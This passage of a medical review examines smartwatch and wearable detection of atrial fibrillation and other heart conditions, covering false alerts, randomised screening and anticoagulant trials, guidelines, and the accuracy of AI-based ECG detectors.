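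*Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals and home blood pressure* followed people in Michigan who had both an Apple Watch and a home blood pressure monitor that could detect an irregular heartbeat. Of the 76 people evaluated after an alert, 32 (42%) reported anxiety about it, which was mild for 26 and moderate for 6, but their average score on a standard anxiety questionnaire was in the normal range. These results may not apply to watches, because most of the alerts came from the blood pressure monitor, and at most 15 of the 86 people eligible for evaluation could have had one from the watch.

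False alerts may have more lasting effects on people who are already ill. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches are Associated with Decreased Perceived Physical* reports that stroke survivors who received false alerts felt physically worse and less confident about managing their symptoms. The trial was small, short and not designed to measure these effects.

The opposite danger is that a wearer takes the absence of an alert as proof of a healthy heart. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should use a watch to rule out AF, because its sensitivity for the AF that doctors would treat is unknown. In Apple's survey, 3,070 people reported AF without an alert, so there are many opportunities for false reassurance, but this figure does not show how many people put off seeing a doctor.

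In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients with a watch ECG said that a normal result made them feel safe and an abnormal one could make them anxious. Some had symptoms that ended before they could start a recording. A normal ECG a minute later may reassure these patients without showing their heart rhythm during the symptoms.

### People whom the label excludes

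Asking people whether they have AF does not reliably exclude those who do. Everyone in Fitbit's study had confirmed that they had no AF diagnosis and took no anticoagulants, but doctors found this was wrong for 142 (8%) of the 1,671 people who had a video visit. In Huawei's care programme, 29 of the 216 patients already had an AF diagnosis. The share is probably much lower among all users, because people with AF are the most likely to get an alert and therefore to see a doctor.

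Many patients use a watch because they have AF. *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* (2026) describes patients who used watches to confirm episodes and then cut down on alcohol, caffeine or social commitments. People without symptoms valued the watch for revealing episodes they would not have noticed. Such lifestyle changes carry little risk even if the watch is wrong, but stopping an anticoagulant because the watch has sent no alerts would be dangerous, since Apple's notification feature missed most of the long episodes in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*.

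Watches may also lead to more treatment for patients with AF. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared wearable users with similar non-users among 16,320 such patients. Over 90 days, the users received more health care, especially ablation, but their pulse rates were no better controlled. The watches may have detected AF that needed treatment, or people who wanted more treatment may have been more likely to buy one. Matching patients on their medical records cannot fully separate these explanations.

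Children are the other main group outside the label. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* reports that some families sought a cardiologist mainly because of a notification. The study could not establish how often such alerts were false, because it had no simultaneous medical recordings and included only children who had reached a large specialist centre.

### Whether young, low-risk users should get alerts

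Researchers who ran the large studies generally favour alerts. The Stanford team argues that an alert rate of 0.52% should ease fears that healthy people will be flooded with warnings, and that alerts bring people with an often undiagnosed disease to a doctor. Lubitz and colleagues add that people can reduce the harm from AF by exercising, losing weight and drinking less, which may benefit patients too young to need anticoagulants. They also note that the alerts tend to find people with a lot of AF. The median AF burden was 7% in their study, compared with 2% or less in studies that gave patches to people at higher risk without checking their pulse first.

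Johnson and colleagues, a group of cardiologists and researchers in Europe and North America, object mainly to the effect on other patients. They estimate that 560 million people have a suitable watch. If 0.8% of them received an alert and then wore a patch for a week, doctors and technicians would have to analyse 31 million days of ECG recordings. They expect this to confirm 3.5 million cases of AF, which would require 78% of the people alerted to have AF. At the rate of about one in three found in Apple's and Fitbit's studies, the patches would confirm 1.5 million cases. The estimate also assumes that every owner uses the feature and that everyone alerted wears a patch, but only about a fifth did in the studies.

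The objection is strongest where recording equipment and staff are scarce. Johnson and colleagues report that a week of monitoring finds AF in 15% to 24% of patients after a stroke, and that many of these patients get less monitoring than experts recommend. A patch finds AF in more of the people who get a watch alert, about 33%. It would still do more good for stroke patients if each case of AF found in them prevented at least 1.4 to 2.2 times as much harm as a case found after an alert. That seems likely if the person with the alert is a healthy 40-year-old, because a previous stroke greatly raises the risk of another.

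Huawei's results show that few young users could benefit from anticoagulants. Of the 216 people with AF in its care programme, 91 were at low risk of stroke. Only 46 had both newly detected AF and a high risk of stroke, about one for every 4,100 people who used the devices. The true number of such people is probably somewhat higher, because more than a third of the people alerted had no follow-up.

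The objections to alerts for young people therefore apply mainly to giving them all the same follow-up. Recording a 30-second ECG on the watch after an alert takes little effort, and it could reveal a dangerously fast heart rate at any age. Johnson and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the watch prompts the wearer to record an ECG, software analyses it, and doctors see only the recordings that suggest an arrhythmia. They would offer long-term monitoring to people who receive an alert and also have a high risk of stroke or heart failure. However, AF may stop before the wearer records the ECG, so a normal result could falsely reassure someone whose alert was correct.

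## Randomised trials of detection and stroke prevention

The large studies of Apple, Fitbit and Huawei users had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether alerts benefit users. Some people who learned of their AF from a watch would have found out soon anyway, through symptoms or a routine check. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a watch or to ordinary care. If the groups are large enough, they start out similar, and any later difference in diagnoses, treatment or strokes is due to the watch.

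A watch can prevent a stroke only if it finds AF that ordinary care would have missed and the wearer then starts a treatment that stops a clot from forming. Trials have shown that watches find more AF, but none has yet shown that they prevent strokes.

### EQUAL

The best trial of a watch so far is EQUAL, which Nicole van Steijn and colleagues ran at two Dutch cardiology centres. *Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports the results for 437 people aged 65 or over with no history of AF. All had a raised CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates the risk of stroke in AF from age, female sex, high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease and earlier stroke. Men needed at least two points and women at least three, so anyone aged 75 or over qualified by age alone.

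The researchers gave 219 people an Apple Watch Series 5 or 8 for six months, while the other 218 received ordinary care. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, the watch group had to wear the device for at least 12 waking hours a day and record an ECG whenever they had symptoms or an irregular-pulse alert. Two trained cardiac nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and discussed any suspected arrhythmia with a cardiologist. The team phoned the patient if the cardiologist confirmed the arrhythmia.

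Doctors diagnosed new AF in 21 people with a watch (9.6%) and in five without one (2.3%). That is one extra diagnosis for every 14 people who got a watch, but there were only 26 cases, so the true figure could be from about 9 to 34.

Most of the gap between the groups is in AF without symptoms. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* reports that 12 of the 21 patients with AF in the watch group (57%) had no symptoms, while all five in the other group had some. The watch group therefore had nine patients with symptomatic AF against five in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nineteen of the 21 had AF that came and went, which a single ECG at a clinic usually misses.

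Without review by nurses and cardiologists, nearly half of the people with a recording labelled AF might have gone to their doctor with a false result. TCTMD reports that 37 people had at least one watch ECG that was at first labelled AF, but only 20 of them had it, a PPV of 54%. The other 17 were about 9% of the people in the watch group without AF. Participants sent in a median of 21 recordings each, so even accurate software had many chances to produce a false positive.

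### What EQUAL can and cannot show

The two groups probably had about the same amount of AF, and the watch group had more diagnoses because it was monitored more closely. According to NEJM Clinician, doctors followed the ordinary-care patients at their own discretion, and the researchers then asked those patients about any new diagnoses. Only 22.9% of them had standard rhythm monitoring during the trial. EQUAL therefore shows that six months of monitoring with a watch finds more AF than ordinary care, but not that it finds more than another monitoring method, such as an ECG patch worn for two weeks.

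The trial was also open-label, as CRTonline notes, so everyone knew who had a watch. This is very unlikely to have caused false diagnoses, since a diagnosis required an ECG showing at least 30 seconds of AF, but it may have made patients quicker to report palpitations and doctors quicker to order tests. The watch group had slightly more standard monitoring (27.4%), but that gap is too small to explain a fourfold difference in diagnoses.

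Everyone with a diagnosis started an anticoagulant, so the watch also changed treatment. The trial was too small to show whether the treatment improved outcomes. The watch group had one stroke and one cardiovascular death, and the other group had two heart attacks. Emergency visits were less common in the watch group (5.9% against 8.3%), but chance could easily explain all of these differences. A Dutch foundation paid for the trial, and Apple lent the watches.

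Two other trials found a similar pattern. In eBRAVE-AF, a German trial, one group checked their pulse with a smartphone. The groups swapped after six months, and 4,752 people took part in the second phase. Freyer (2025), in *Does digital screening for atrial fibrillation reach its target group*, reports that digital screening more than doubled the detection of AF that called for treatment in both phases. Because the groups swapped, the result is unlikely to be due to one group having more AF. *Wearable Arrhythmia Detection* lists eBRAVE-AF as the first randomised trial to demonstrate the "clinical benefit" of digital screening. This overstates the result, because finding treatable AF is only a step towards a benefit.

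Another trial, by Ahluwalia and colleagues, tested watch ECGs after ablation in 168 people. According to 9to5Mac, the watch group recorded an ECG every day, while the comparison group had clinic visits at three, six and 12 months, with longer recordings if they had symptoms. Monitoring detected recurrent AF in 52.9% of the watch group and 34.9% of the comparison group. The American College of Cardiology reports that the watch group also had fewer unplanned hospital stays. That result is more interesting than the extra detections, because a hospital stay gets noticed with or without a watch. But patients who can send an ECG to a clinical team may avoid hospital because they get quick advice, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the watch itself.

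### Heartline

Heartline is by far the largest randomised trial of a smartwatch. Johnson & Johnson, which sells an anticoagulant in the United States, launched it with Apple in February 2020 to test whether the watch and a phone app could reduce the risk of stroke (Johnson & Johnson, 2020). *Apple And J&J Collaborate On Large Atrial Fibrillation Study* (Citeline) gives the planned size as 150,000 people. *Direct-to-Participant Enrollment in a Virtual Trial* (Hills, Korjian and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34,244 had enrolled by the end of recruitment in December 2022.

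The participants were Americans aged 65 or over with an iPhone and no Apple Watch. For every person who got only the phone app, three got the app and a watch with both AF features. One part of the trial enrolled people without AF, and another enrolled people who already had it and were on an anticoagulant. *Does Early Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Reduce the Risk of Thromboembolic Events?* (2023) gives the main outcome as the time until a doctor diagnoses AF. The researchers confirm the diagnosis from insurance claims. Stroke is included only in a secondary outcome that combines six kinds of event, including death.

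The Heartline trial ended on 23 January 2025, according to the copy of its registration in BiotechHunter's *A Study to Investigate if Early Atrial Fibrillation (AF) Diagnosis Reduces Risk*. A year later, TCTMD expected the results at the American College of Cardiology's meeting in late March 2026. *ACC 2026 what to watch*, a preview by the blogger bishnusubedi (2026), lists 27 late-breaking trials, but Heartline is not among them. Nor is it in the college's own list for the final day (American College of Cardiology (2026)). As of early December 2026, its main results appear to be unpublished.

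The investigators' publications cover recruitment and participation. *The Heartline Experience* (2025) reports that 86% of participants were still using the app every week after two years, so dropout should not undermine the trial. The sample is less reassuring, because only 2.7% of those who gave their details were Black, 93% were White, and everyone had been willing to install a study app. People in the comparison group are also free to buy their own watches, which would make the two groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

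### Screening trials that counted strokes

Trials of other devices have followed people long enough to count strokes. In LOOP, a Danish trial, 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke received either an implanted monitor or ordinary care. Doctors recommended an anticoagulant if the monitor showed an AF episode lasting six minutes or longer. Diederichsen and colleagues used recordings from this trial to simulate shorter tests.

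After more than five years, 31.8% of the monitored group had an AF diagnosis, compared with 12.2% of the control group, and 29.7% were on an anticoagulant, compared with 13.1%. Strokes or clots elsewhere in the body occurred in 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of an event in two groups over time, was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.61 to 1.05), so the difference was not statistically significant. Major bleeding occurred in 4.3% of the monitored group and 3.5% of the control group, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

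LOOP's results are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit from screening or no benefit, although people often cite the trial as proof that screening does not work. Monitoring put an extra 16.6% of the group on anticoagulants. If those people had the same stroke risk as everybody else, and treatment prevented two-thirds of their strokes, the whole group would have had about 11% fewer strokes, an effect LOOP was too small to detect.

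STROKESTOP, in Sweden, was larger and used less intensive monitoring. The researchers invited half of the 75- and 76-year-olds in two regions, about 14,000 people, to record a short ECG at home twice a day for two weeks. After almost seven years, 31.9% of those invited had had a stroke, a clot elsewhere or a serious bleed, or had died from any cause, compared with 33.0% of those not invited. The hazard ratio was 0.96, with an upper confidence limit of 1.00. This is the best result reported by any large screening trial, but it is only just statistically significant, and the combined outcome includes more deaths from any cause than strokes. Only 51% of those invited took part, so the effect on those who were screened was probably larger.

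A lead in diagnoses from screening can shrink over time, as it did in the British AMALFI trial. Researchers posted an ECG patch, to be worn for two weeks, to a randomly chosen group of people aged 65 or over at high risk of stroke. After two and a half years, 6.8% of this group had an AF diagnosis, compared with 5.4% of the control group, because doctors had found much of the remaining AF without a patch. The patch group took anticoagulants for an average of only about two weeks longer, and stroke rates were similar (2.7% with the patch and 2.5% without). EQUAL measured its gap of 9.6% to 2.3% over six months, with the watch in use throughout, and this gap too might narrow over several years.

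### Treating brief AF

Treatment may not be worthwhile even for AF that doctors would otherwise have missed. Two trials tested anticoagulants in people whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded AF that had never appeared on an ordinary ECG. NOAH-AFNET 6 compared edoxaban with a placebo, or with aspirin in patients who had another reason to take aspirin. ARTESiA compared apixaban with aspirin. The participants' average age was 77 in one trial and 78 in the other.

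| | NOAH-AFNET 6 | ARTESiA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,536 | 4,012 |
| Typical longest episode of AF | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Strokes per 100 people a year, anticoagulant against control | 0.9 against 1.1 | 0.8 against 1.2 |
| Major bleeds per 100 people a year, anticoagulant against control | 2.1 against 1.0 | 1.7 against 0.9 |

The stroke figures for NOAH-AFNET 6 cover only ischaemic strokes, while those for ARTESiA cover all strokes and clots elsewhere in the body. NOAH-AFNET 6 stopped early, partly because of bleeding, and found no significant difference in strokes. In ARTESiA, apixaban cut strokes by 37%. The two trials' results are more consistent than the headlines suggested. A pooled analysis found that anticoagulants reduced ischaemic strokes by about a third and increased major bleeds by about 60%.

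Strokes were rare without an anticoagulant, at about 1% a year, even though the participants' age and other illnesses put them at high risk. The AF in these trials resembles what a watch finds, since many alerts under Apple's published rule are likely to come from episodes of one to several hours. The comparison is not exact, because people with pacemakers already have a heart problem, and a watch that samples the pulse now and then is most likely to pick up people with a lot of AF.

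Whether apixaban did more good than harm in ARTESiA depends on how a patient weighs a stroke against a bleed. Apixaban caused roughly as many extra bleeds as it prevented strokes, but it halved the number of strokes that killed or disabled people, and most of the bleeds were treatable. The benefit also depended on the patient's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. In patients scoring above 4, apixaban prevented about 1.3 strokes per 100 people a year. In those scoring below 4, it prevented only about 0.1 and caused more bleeds than that. The median score in EQUAL was 3, which falls in the lower group.

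### From extra diagnoses to prevented strokes

Based on EQUAL's result, doctors would diagnose roughly 73 more cases of AF if 1,000 similar people wore a watch. The number of strokes this prevents depends on the kind of AF. The first row of the table assumes that these cases are as dangerous as AF found in a clinic, with an untreated stroke risk of 3% a year (a made-up but plausible figure), and that treatment cuts this risk by two-thirds. The second row uses the stroke rates from ARTESiA.

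| If the extra AF resembles | Strokes prevented per 1,000 wearers a year | Person-years for a conclusive trial |
|---|---|---|
| AF found in a clinic | 1.5 | 136,000 |
| Brief AF, as in ARTESiA | 0.3 | 2.7 million |

In both cases, treating 73 people would also cause about 0.3 major bleeds a year, going by everyone assigned to each drug in ARTESiA.

The last column is based on a stroke rate, from any cause, of 1% a year across the whole group. A trial with two equal groups then needs about 31.4 / (ln *h*)² strokes to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of *h*. In the first row, strokes fall from 10 to 8.5 per 1,000, so *h* is 0.85 and the trial needs about 1,260 strokes. EQUAL had roughly 220 person-years of follow-up, which would produce about two strokes at a rate of 1% a year.

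Heartline is also too small. Because it put three-quarters of its participants in one group, it would need about 190,000 person-years even in the favourable case. Following 34,244 people for two years gives at most about 68,000 person-years, and some of those people already had AF. The original plan for 150,000 people would have provided about 300,000. Heartline can therefore show whether a watch brings diagnoses forward, but a finding of no difference in strokes would be only weak evidence that the watch does not prevent them.

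Even a perfect detector could prevent only a small share of all strokes, because most strokes have causes other than AF and doctors already know about most of the AF that causes the rest.

### Trials under way

The EQUAL researchers hope two trials, REGAL and SAFER, will show whether treating AF found by screening reduces strokes, heart failure or cognitive decline. REGAL, at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, uses AI to identify people likely to have undetected AF from their ordinary ECGs, then screens them. This selection should raise the PPV. SAFER is a British trial in which people aged 70 and over record ECGs at home with a handheld device for three weeks. It is large enough to have strokes as its main outcome, but it does not test a watch.

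REACT-AF is testing whether a smartwatch can safely reduce anticoagulant use. It is enrolling Americans who have infrequent episodes of AF and already take an anticoagulant. One group keeps taking it every day. The other wears an Apple Watch and takes the drug for about a month after the watch detects a long episode. If strokes are no more common in that group, patients could avoid much of the bleeding that anticoagulants cause. The danger is that some patients will go untreated when they have AF, because Apple's notification feature misses many long episodes.

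NOAH-AFNET 6 and ARTESiA tested anticoagulants only in people whose arrhythmia an implanted device had detected. AFNET, a German network, has prepared for a trial of anticoagulants in people whose arrhythmia a wearable had detected. *The Smartphone and Wearable Detected Atrial Arrhythmia in Older Adults*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes the completed feasibility study.

Other new trials study only detection. In UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026), people with high blood pressure get a home blood pressure monitor with or without AF detection, and the aim is to diagnose AF earlier. Find-AF 2 Watch, which Uhe presented in October, had no comparison group without a device.

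### What the guidelines advise

The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, neither recommends AF screening nor advises against it. Its 2022 statement covers people aged 50 or over with no symptoms or previous stroke. It accepted that longer monitoring finds more AF, but found too little evidence that this benefits people. Anticoagulants, meanwhile, are known to cause bleeding.

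The 2024 European guideline goes further, recommending a rhythm check whenever someone aged 65 or over sees a health professional. It also advises countries to consider screening everyone aged 75 or over, and people aged 65 or over with other risk factors, with prolonged ECG monitoring. Michiel Winter, the senior investigator of EQUAL, told TCTMD that doctors do not follow this advice because the guideline does not explain how best to do so. EQUAL offers one method, in which readings from the watch's optical sensor determine when to take an ECG.

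The 2023 American cardiology guideline is closer to the task force's position. It encourages doctors to confirm AF from a wearable's ECG, but states that screening people at high risk of AF has not been proven to reduce strokes or deaths.

The disagreement is mostly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on EQUAL, argues for acting now. It contrasts AF with slow-growing prostate cancer, which screening often finds in men it would never have harmed. With AF, the commentary argues, the risk of stroke returns every year, so each year of earlier treatment brings some benefit. The distinction is fair, but the argument assumes that AF detected by a watch carries a substantial yearly risk of stroke. At the stroke rates in ARTESiA, many people would be overdiagnosed, taking a drug for life when they would never have had a stroke without it.

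The best age for screening is also disputed. The American College of Cardiology's *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (2025) suggests that screening may do the most good between 65 and 74, because bleeding is less common at that age and a disabling stroke takes away more years of healthy life. However, younger people have fewer strokes to prevent, and ARTESiA's results by risk score suggest that patients at the highest risk benefit most from treatment. LOOP and STROKESTOP enrolled nobody under 70, so neither trial can settle the question.

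The American guideline bases treatment of device-detected AF on how long the episodes last. It considers an anticoagulant reasonable for episodes of 24 hours or more in people with a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score of at least 2, and possibly reasonable for episodes between five minutes and 24 hours if the score is at least 3. It advises against anticoagulants for episodes shorter than five minutes. The European guideline allows treatment of brief AF in people with a high risk of stroke and a low risk of bleeding. The duration thresholds come from implanted devices, which record heart rhythm continuously. A watch alert and the short ECG that follows it cannot show whether an episode lasted one hour or thirty, so a doctor may need a longer recording before applying the thresholds.

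## What happens when the scope is widened

A detector can appear less accurate for three reasons when its scope widens. It may encounter more unfamiliar cases, which is the argument for a narrow scope. The added diseases may be harder to detect in the signal than AF. Or researchers may have tested it on too few patients with each disease to know how accurate it is. Apple's hypertension feature helps distinguish between these explanations because it uses the same sensor as the AF alert and also looks for only one condition.

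### One more condition on the same wrist

Companies have mostly widened their watches one disease at a time. FDA's list of wearable devices includes features for sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) from Samsung in February 2024 and Apple in September 2024. *FDA clears loss-of-pulse detection on Google Pixel Watch 3* (Boyle, 2025) reports the clearance of a feature that detects when the wearer's heart stops and calls emergency services. Apple's hypertension feature followed in September 2025. Each feature is authorised separately and covers one condition, so a watch with several of them is a collection of narrow devices.

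According to Apple (2025), the hypertension feature records 60 seconds of pulse signal about every two hours while the wearer is awake and sitting still. A neural network turns each recording into a set of numbers, and a simpler model turns those into a score for hypertension. The software averages the scores over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average passes a threshold, but it never displays a blood pressure reading.

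The FDA (2025) cleared the feature for people aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have no diagnosis of hypertension. In Apple's main study, 2,229 people wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home, and 1,863 of them supplied enough data.

| Feature | People in the main analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF notification 2.0 | 432 | 88.6% | 99.3% |
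| Hypertension notification | 1,863 | 41.2% | 92.3% |

The most likely reason the hypertension feature performs worse than the AF feature is that hypertension is harder to detect from the wrist. AF changes the timing of heartbeats in an obvious way, whereas the software has to infer hypertension from subtler features of the pulse wave. Apple chose a threshold that limits false alerts at the expense of missing more cases, but that cannot explain the gap because the hypertension feature does worse on both measures. Weak validation cannot explain it either, since the hypertension study was about four times as large as the AF study.

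Hypertension also has no natural boundary. Doctors set the threshold at an average blood pressure of 130/80, but people just below it differ little from people just above it.

| Average blood pressure at home | People alerted |
|---|---|
| Normal (below 120/80) | 46 of 970 (4.7%) |
| Elevated (120–129, with the lower figure below 80) | 53 of 308 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130–134, or 80–84) | 90 of 304 (29.6%) |
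| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 151 of 281 (53.7%) |

Among people without hypertension, the quarter with elevated blood pressure received more than half of the false alerts. This fits the prediction that a narrow detector's false alerts come mainly from conditions that resemble its target.

False alerts also tend to go to the same people. If 7.7% of people without hypertension received a false alert in each 30-day period, regardless of whether they had received one before, 38% would have had at least one after six periods. In a two-year study of 187 people without hypertension, about 14% had at least one over six periods, after adjustment for differences between the two studies' participants.

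A feature with a narrow scope can still produce mostly false positives if the disease is rare. Apple's predicate was Viz HCM, hospital software that searches a 12-lead ECG for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. Its specificity is 99.1%, far higher than the hypertension feature's. But the disease affects about 0.2% of people, and at that prevalence only 13.7% of the software's positive results would be correct. For the hypertension feature, 70.9% of positive results were correct, because 31.4% of the participants had hypertension.

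A feature that uses more of the pulse wave probably depends more on its hardware. Apple offers hypertension alerts only on recent watches, and its approved plan for future changes includes a test for new hardware. In that test, participants wear two watches for 30 days, one on each wrist, and swap them halfway through.

Each new feature adds its own false alerts. If the AF feature wrongly alerts 0.7% of people and the hypertension feature 7.7%, and the errors are independent, about 8.3% of people with neither condition would get at least one false alert within a month. Almost all of those alerts would come from the hypertension feature.

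### Other rhythms in the same recording

A watch ECG can show rhythms other than AF. *Artificial intelligence–based electrocardiogram analysis improves atrial arrhythmia detection from a smartwatch electrocardiogram*, by Chemaly, Cellier and colleagues, tests a neural network designed to detect atrial arrhythmias, which include AF and atrial flutter. The researchers recorded Apple Watch ECGs from 400 patients in one hospital's heart-rhythm department and compared the network with Apple's app.

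| | Neural network | Apple's app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91% | 61% |
| Specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Recordings classified | 99% | 78% |

The network was designed to detect flutter as well as AF, and it detected far more than the app with only a slight loss of specificity. Part of its advantage probably comes from the choice of target, because Apple designed its app to recognise AF and not flutter. The wider target is more useful for patients, though, since flutter can also lead to stroke. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the confidence interval for the app's sensitivity runs from 44% to 75%, much wider than the network's, even though both analysed the same patients.

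PulseAI (2026) announced on 5 November that the FDA had cleared its software for analysing arrhythmias in ECGs from wearables. Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) describes the software as a tool to help clinicians find possible abnormalities. In the Irish study, PulseAI's network left far fewer recordings unclassified than Apple's app. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* reports that the network was also more consistent when people repeated a recording, with a kappa of 0.96 compared with 0.77 for Apple's app, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the study measured accuracy only for AF, so it gives little information about the software's accuracy on other arrhythmias.

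Rare disorders are a harder test. People with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (WPW) are born with an extra connection between the atria and the ventricles, which lets impulses bypass the atrioventricular node. The syndrome affects one to three people in 1,000 and occasionally causes sudden death. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.57 million single-lead ECGs that 87,836 people in China had made with portable devices. The software flagged 16,457 of the ECGs, or 0.46%, as WPW.

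Cardiologists reviewed a recording only if the user asked. They confirmed WPW in 25 of the 1,984 flagged recordings they reviewed and found it in 30 of 46,120 unflagged ones. These counts give a sensitivity of 45.5% and a specificity of 95.9%.

Both figures are misleading, because users were nine times as likely to request a review if the software had flagged WPW. Across all the recordings, specificity must have been at least 99.5%, since the software flagged fewer than 0.5% of them. Sensitivity was probably well below 45.5%. If the unreviewed recordings contained missed cases as often as the reviewed ones, the software missed about 2,300 cases. Sensitivity would then be about 28% even if one in 18 flags was correct, the researchers' figure for ideal conditions. It would be higher if the people who asked for a review were more likely than others to have WPW.

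Of the 1,959 false positives, 1,700 came from recordings with no other heart condition, so unfamiliar heart conditions do not seem to be the main cause of the errors. False AF results, by contrast, come mostly from similar rhythms. WPW appears as small changes in the shape of the trace, which noise or normal variation may mimic more easily than they mimic AF. Validation is also weak, because more than three million recordings produced only 55 confirmed examples of WPW. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points requires 139 examples.

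### Thirteen heart conditions from one lead

Structural heart problems, such as leaking valves and enlarged chambers, do not always disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors normally diagnose them with an ultrasound scan. In *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise 13 such conditions from a single ECG lead.

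The researchers started with 37,389 ECGs, each paired with a doctor's report of an ultrasound scan. One network turned the ECGs into lists of numbers, and another did the same with the reports. Training adjusted the networks so that each ECG's numbers became more like those of its own report and less like those of other reports. They then kept the ECG network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its output. This method needs no expert to label each ECG by hand.

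He and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible score threshold. AUROC equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

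The researchers tested the model on ECGs from the Beijing hospital that supplied the training data, on later ECGs from that hospital, and on ECGs from a hospital in Tianjin. The table shows four of the conditions and the average of all 13.

| Condition | Beijing | Beijing, later | Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping by the left ventricle | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.866 |
| Aortic regurgitation (a leaking valve) | 0.928 | 0.807 | 0.639 |
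| Mitral stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 0.836 | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| Enlarged left atrium | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.610 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

AUROC was lower in Tianjin than in the first Beijing test for 11 of the 13 conditions. The average decrease was moderate, but it combines three quite different situations.

An enlarged left atrium is hard to detect from one lead. The model did poorly even in Beijing, and the narrow confidence interval there (0.648 to 0.680) makes chance an unlikely explanation.

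Aortic regurgitation is the clearest example of trouble with unfamiliar data, because the model's score fell from one of its highest to one of its lowest. The change of hospital does not explain the whole fall, since much of it had already appeared in the later ECGs from Beijing. The original sensitivity of 85% could reflect only 17 of 20 cases, so the first score may have been partly luck. Doctors at the two hospitals may also differ in how mild a leak they report, in which case the diagnoses used to score the model would differ as well as the ECGs. The model may also have relied on a coincidental feature of its training data that is absent elsewhere, which Zvuloni and colleagues call shortcut learning.

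Detection of mitral stenosis was weakly validated. Sensitivity in the first Beijing test was 55.6%, which is consistent with detecting five of nine cases, and the confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.685 to 0.971. The apparent improvement in Tianjin could easily be due to chance.

A model that targets only a few diseases can also lose a good deal of accuracy when it moves to a new hospital. He and colleagues list results for a model that detects only three valve diseases, using 12-lead ECGs and a dataset more than ten times as large. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.105 between its home data and outside data, compared with 0.074 for the 13-condition model. The two models were tested on different patients, so it is not possible to tell from these figures which is more robust.

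Looking for 13 conditions at once more clearly increases false positives. In Tianjin, the model wrongly flagged 49% of ECGs from patients without an enlarged left ventricle and 45% of those from patients without an enlarged left atrium. If the same error rates applied to a person with none of the 13 conditions, the chance of at least one false finding would be at least 49%, and 98% if the errors were independent. Stricter thresholds would reduce these errors but make the model miss more disease.

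A high AUROC does not solve this problem for rare conditions, because AUROC does not depend on prevalence. In Tianjin, the model's sensitivity for mitral stenosis corresponds to detecting 15 of 22 cases. With a specificity of 92.2%, the model would also have flagged about 1,300 ECGs from patients without the condition. Only about 1% of its positive results would have been correct, despite an AUROC of 0.906.

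The word "wearable" in the paper's title is also premature. The researchers used lead I, which runs from arm to arm like a watch ECG, but the recordings apparently came from standard hospital ECGs, since the researchers compared lead I with all 12 leads. Using one lead instead of 12 reduced accuracy only slightly, but noise in a watch recording would change the signal further.

*FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) describes clinical software from Tempus that checks only for signs of high pressure in the arteries of the lungs and gives a yes-or-no result. It accepts 12-lead ECGs recorded at a healthcare facility from patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no earlier diagnosis. It is not for ECGs with paced rhythms. The disease affects about 1% of the population, so limiting use to people with symptoms should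 raise the PPV considerably.

AliveCor (2026), by contrast, reports FDA clearance for 39 findings on its handheld 12-lead ECG system. A device can therefore be cleared for a broad list of findings, but this one's twelve leads provide more information than a watch's single lead, and the company sells it to healthcare providers, who can question an implausible result.

### Models trained on many recordings

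The strongest evidence that varied training data help software with a single narrow task comes from a study by Khurshid and colleagues, described in *Reimagining atrial fibrillation screening beyond age-based thresholds using AI* (Menon, Mahajan and Powell, 2026). The task was to predict who would develop AF within two years, rather than detect AF that was already present.

The researchers trained a neural network on more than 450,000 single-lead recordings taken from hospital 12-lead ECGs. They applied it to 30-second recordings from handheld devices in VITAL-AF, an American trial in people aged 65 or over. Software selected the least noisy ten seconds of each recording. Without any training on handheld recordings, the network reached an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.667 for a network trained from scratch on the trial's own recordings. Further training on handheld recordings did not meaningfully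 improve the first network.

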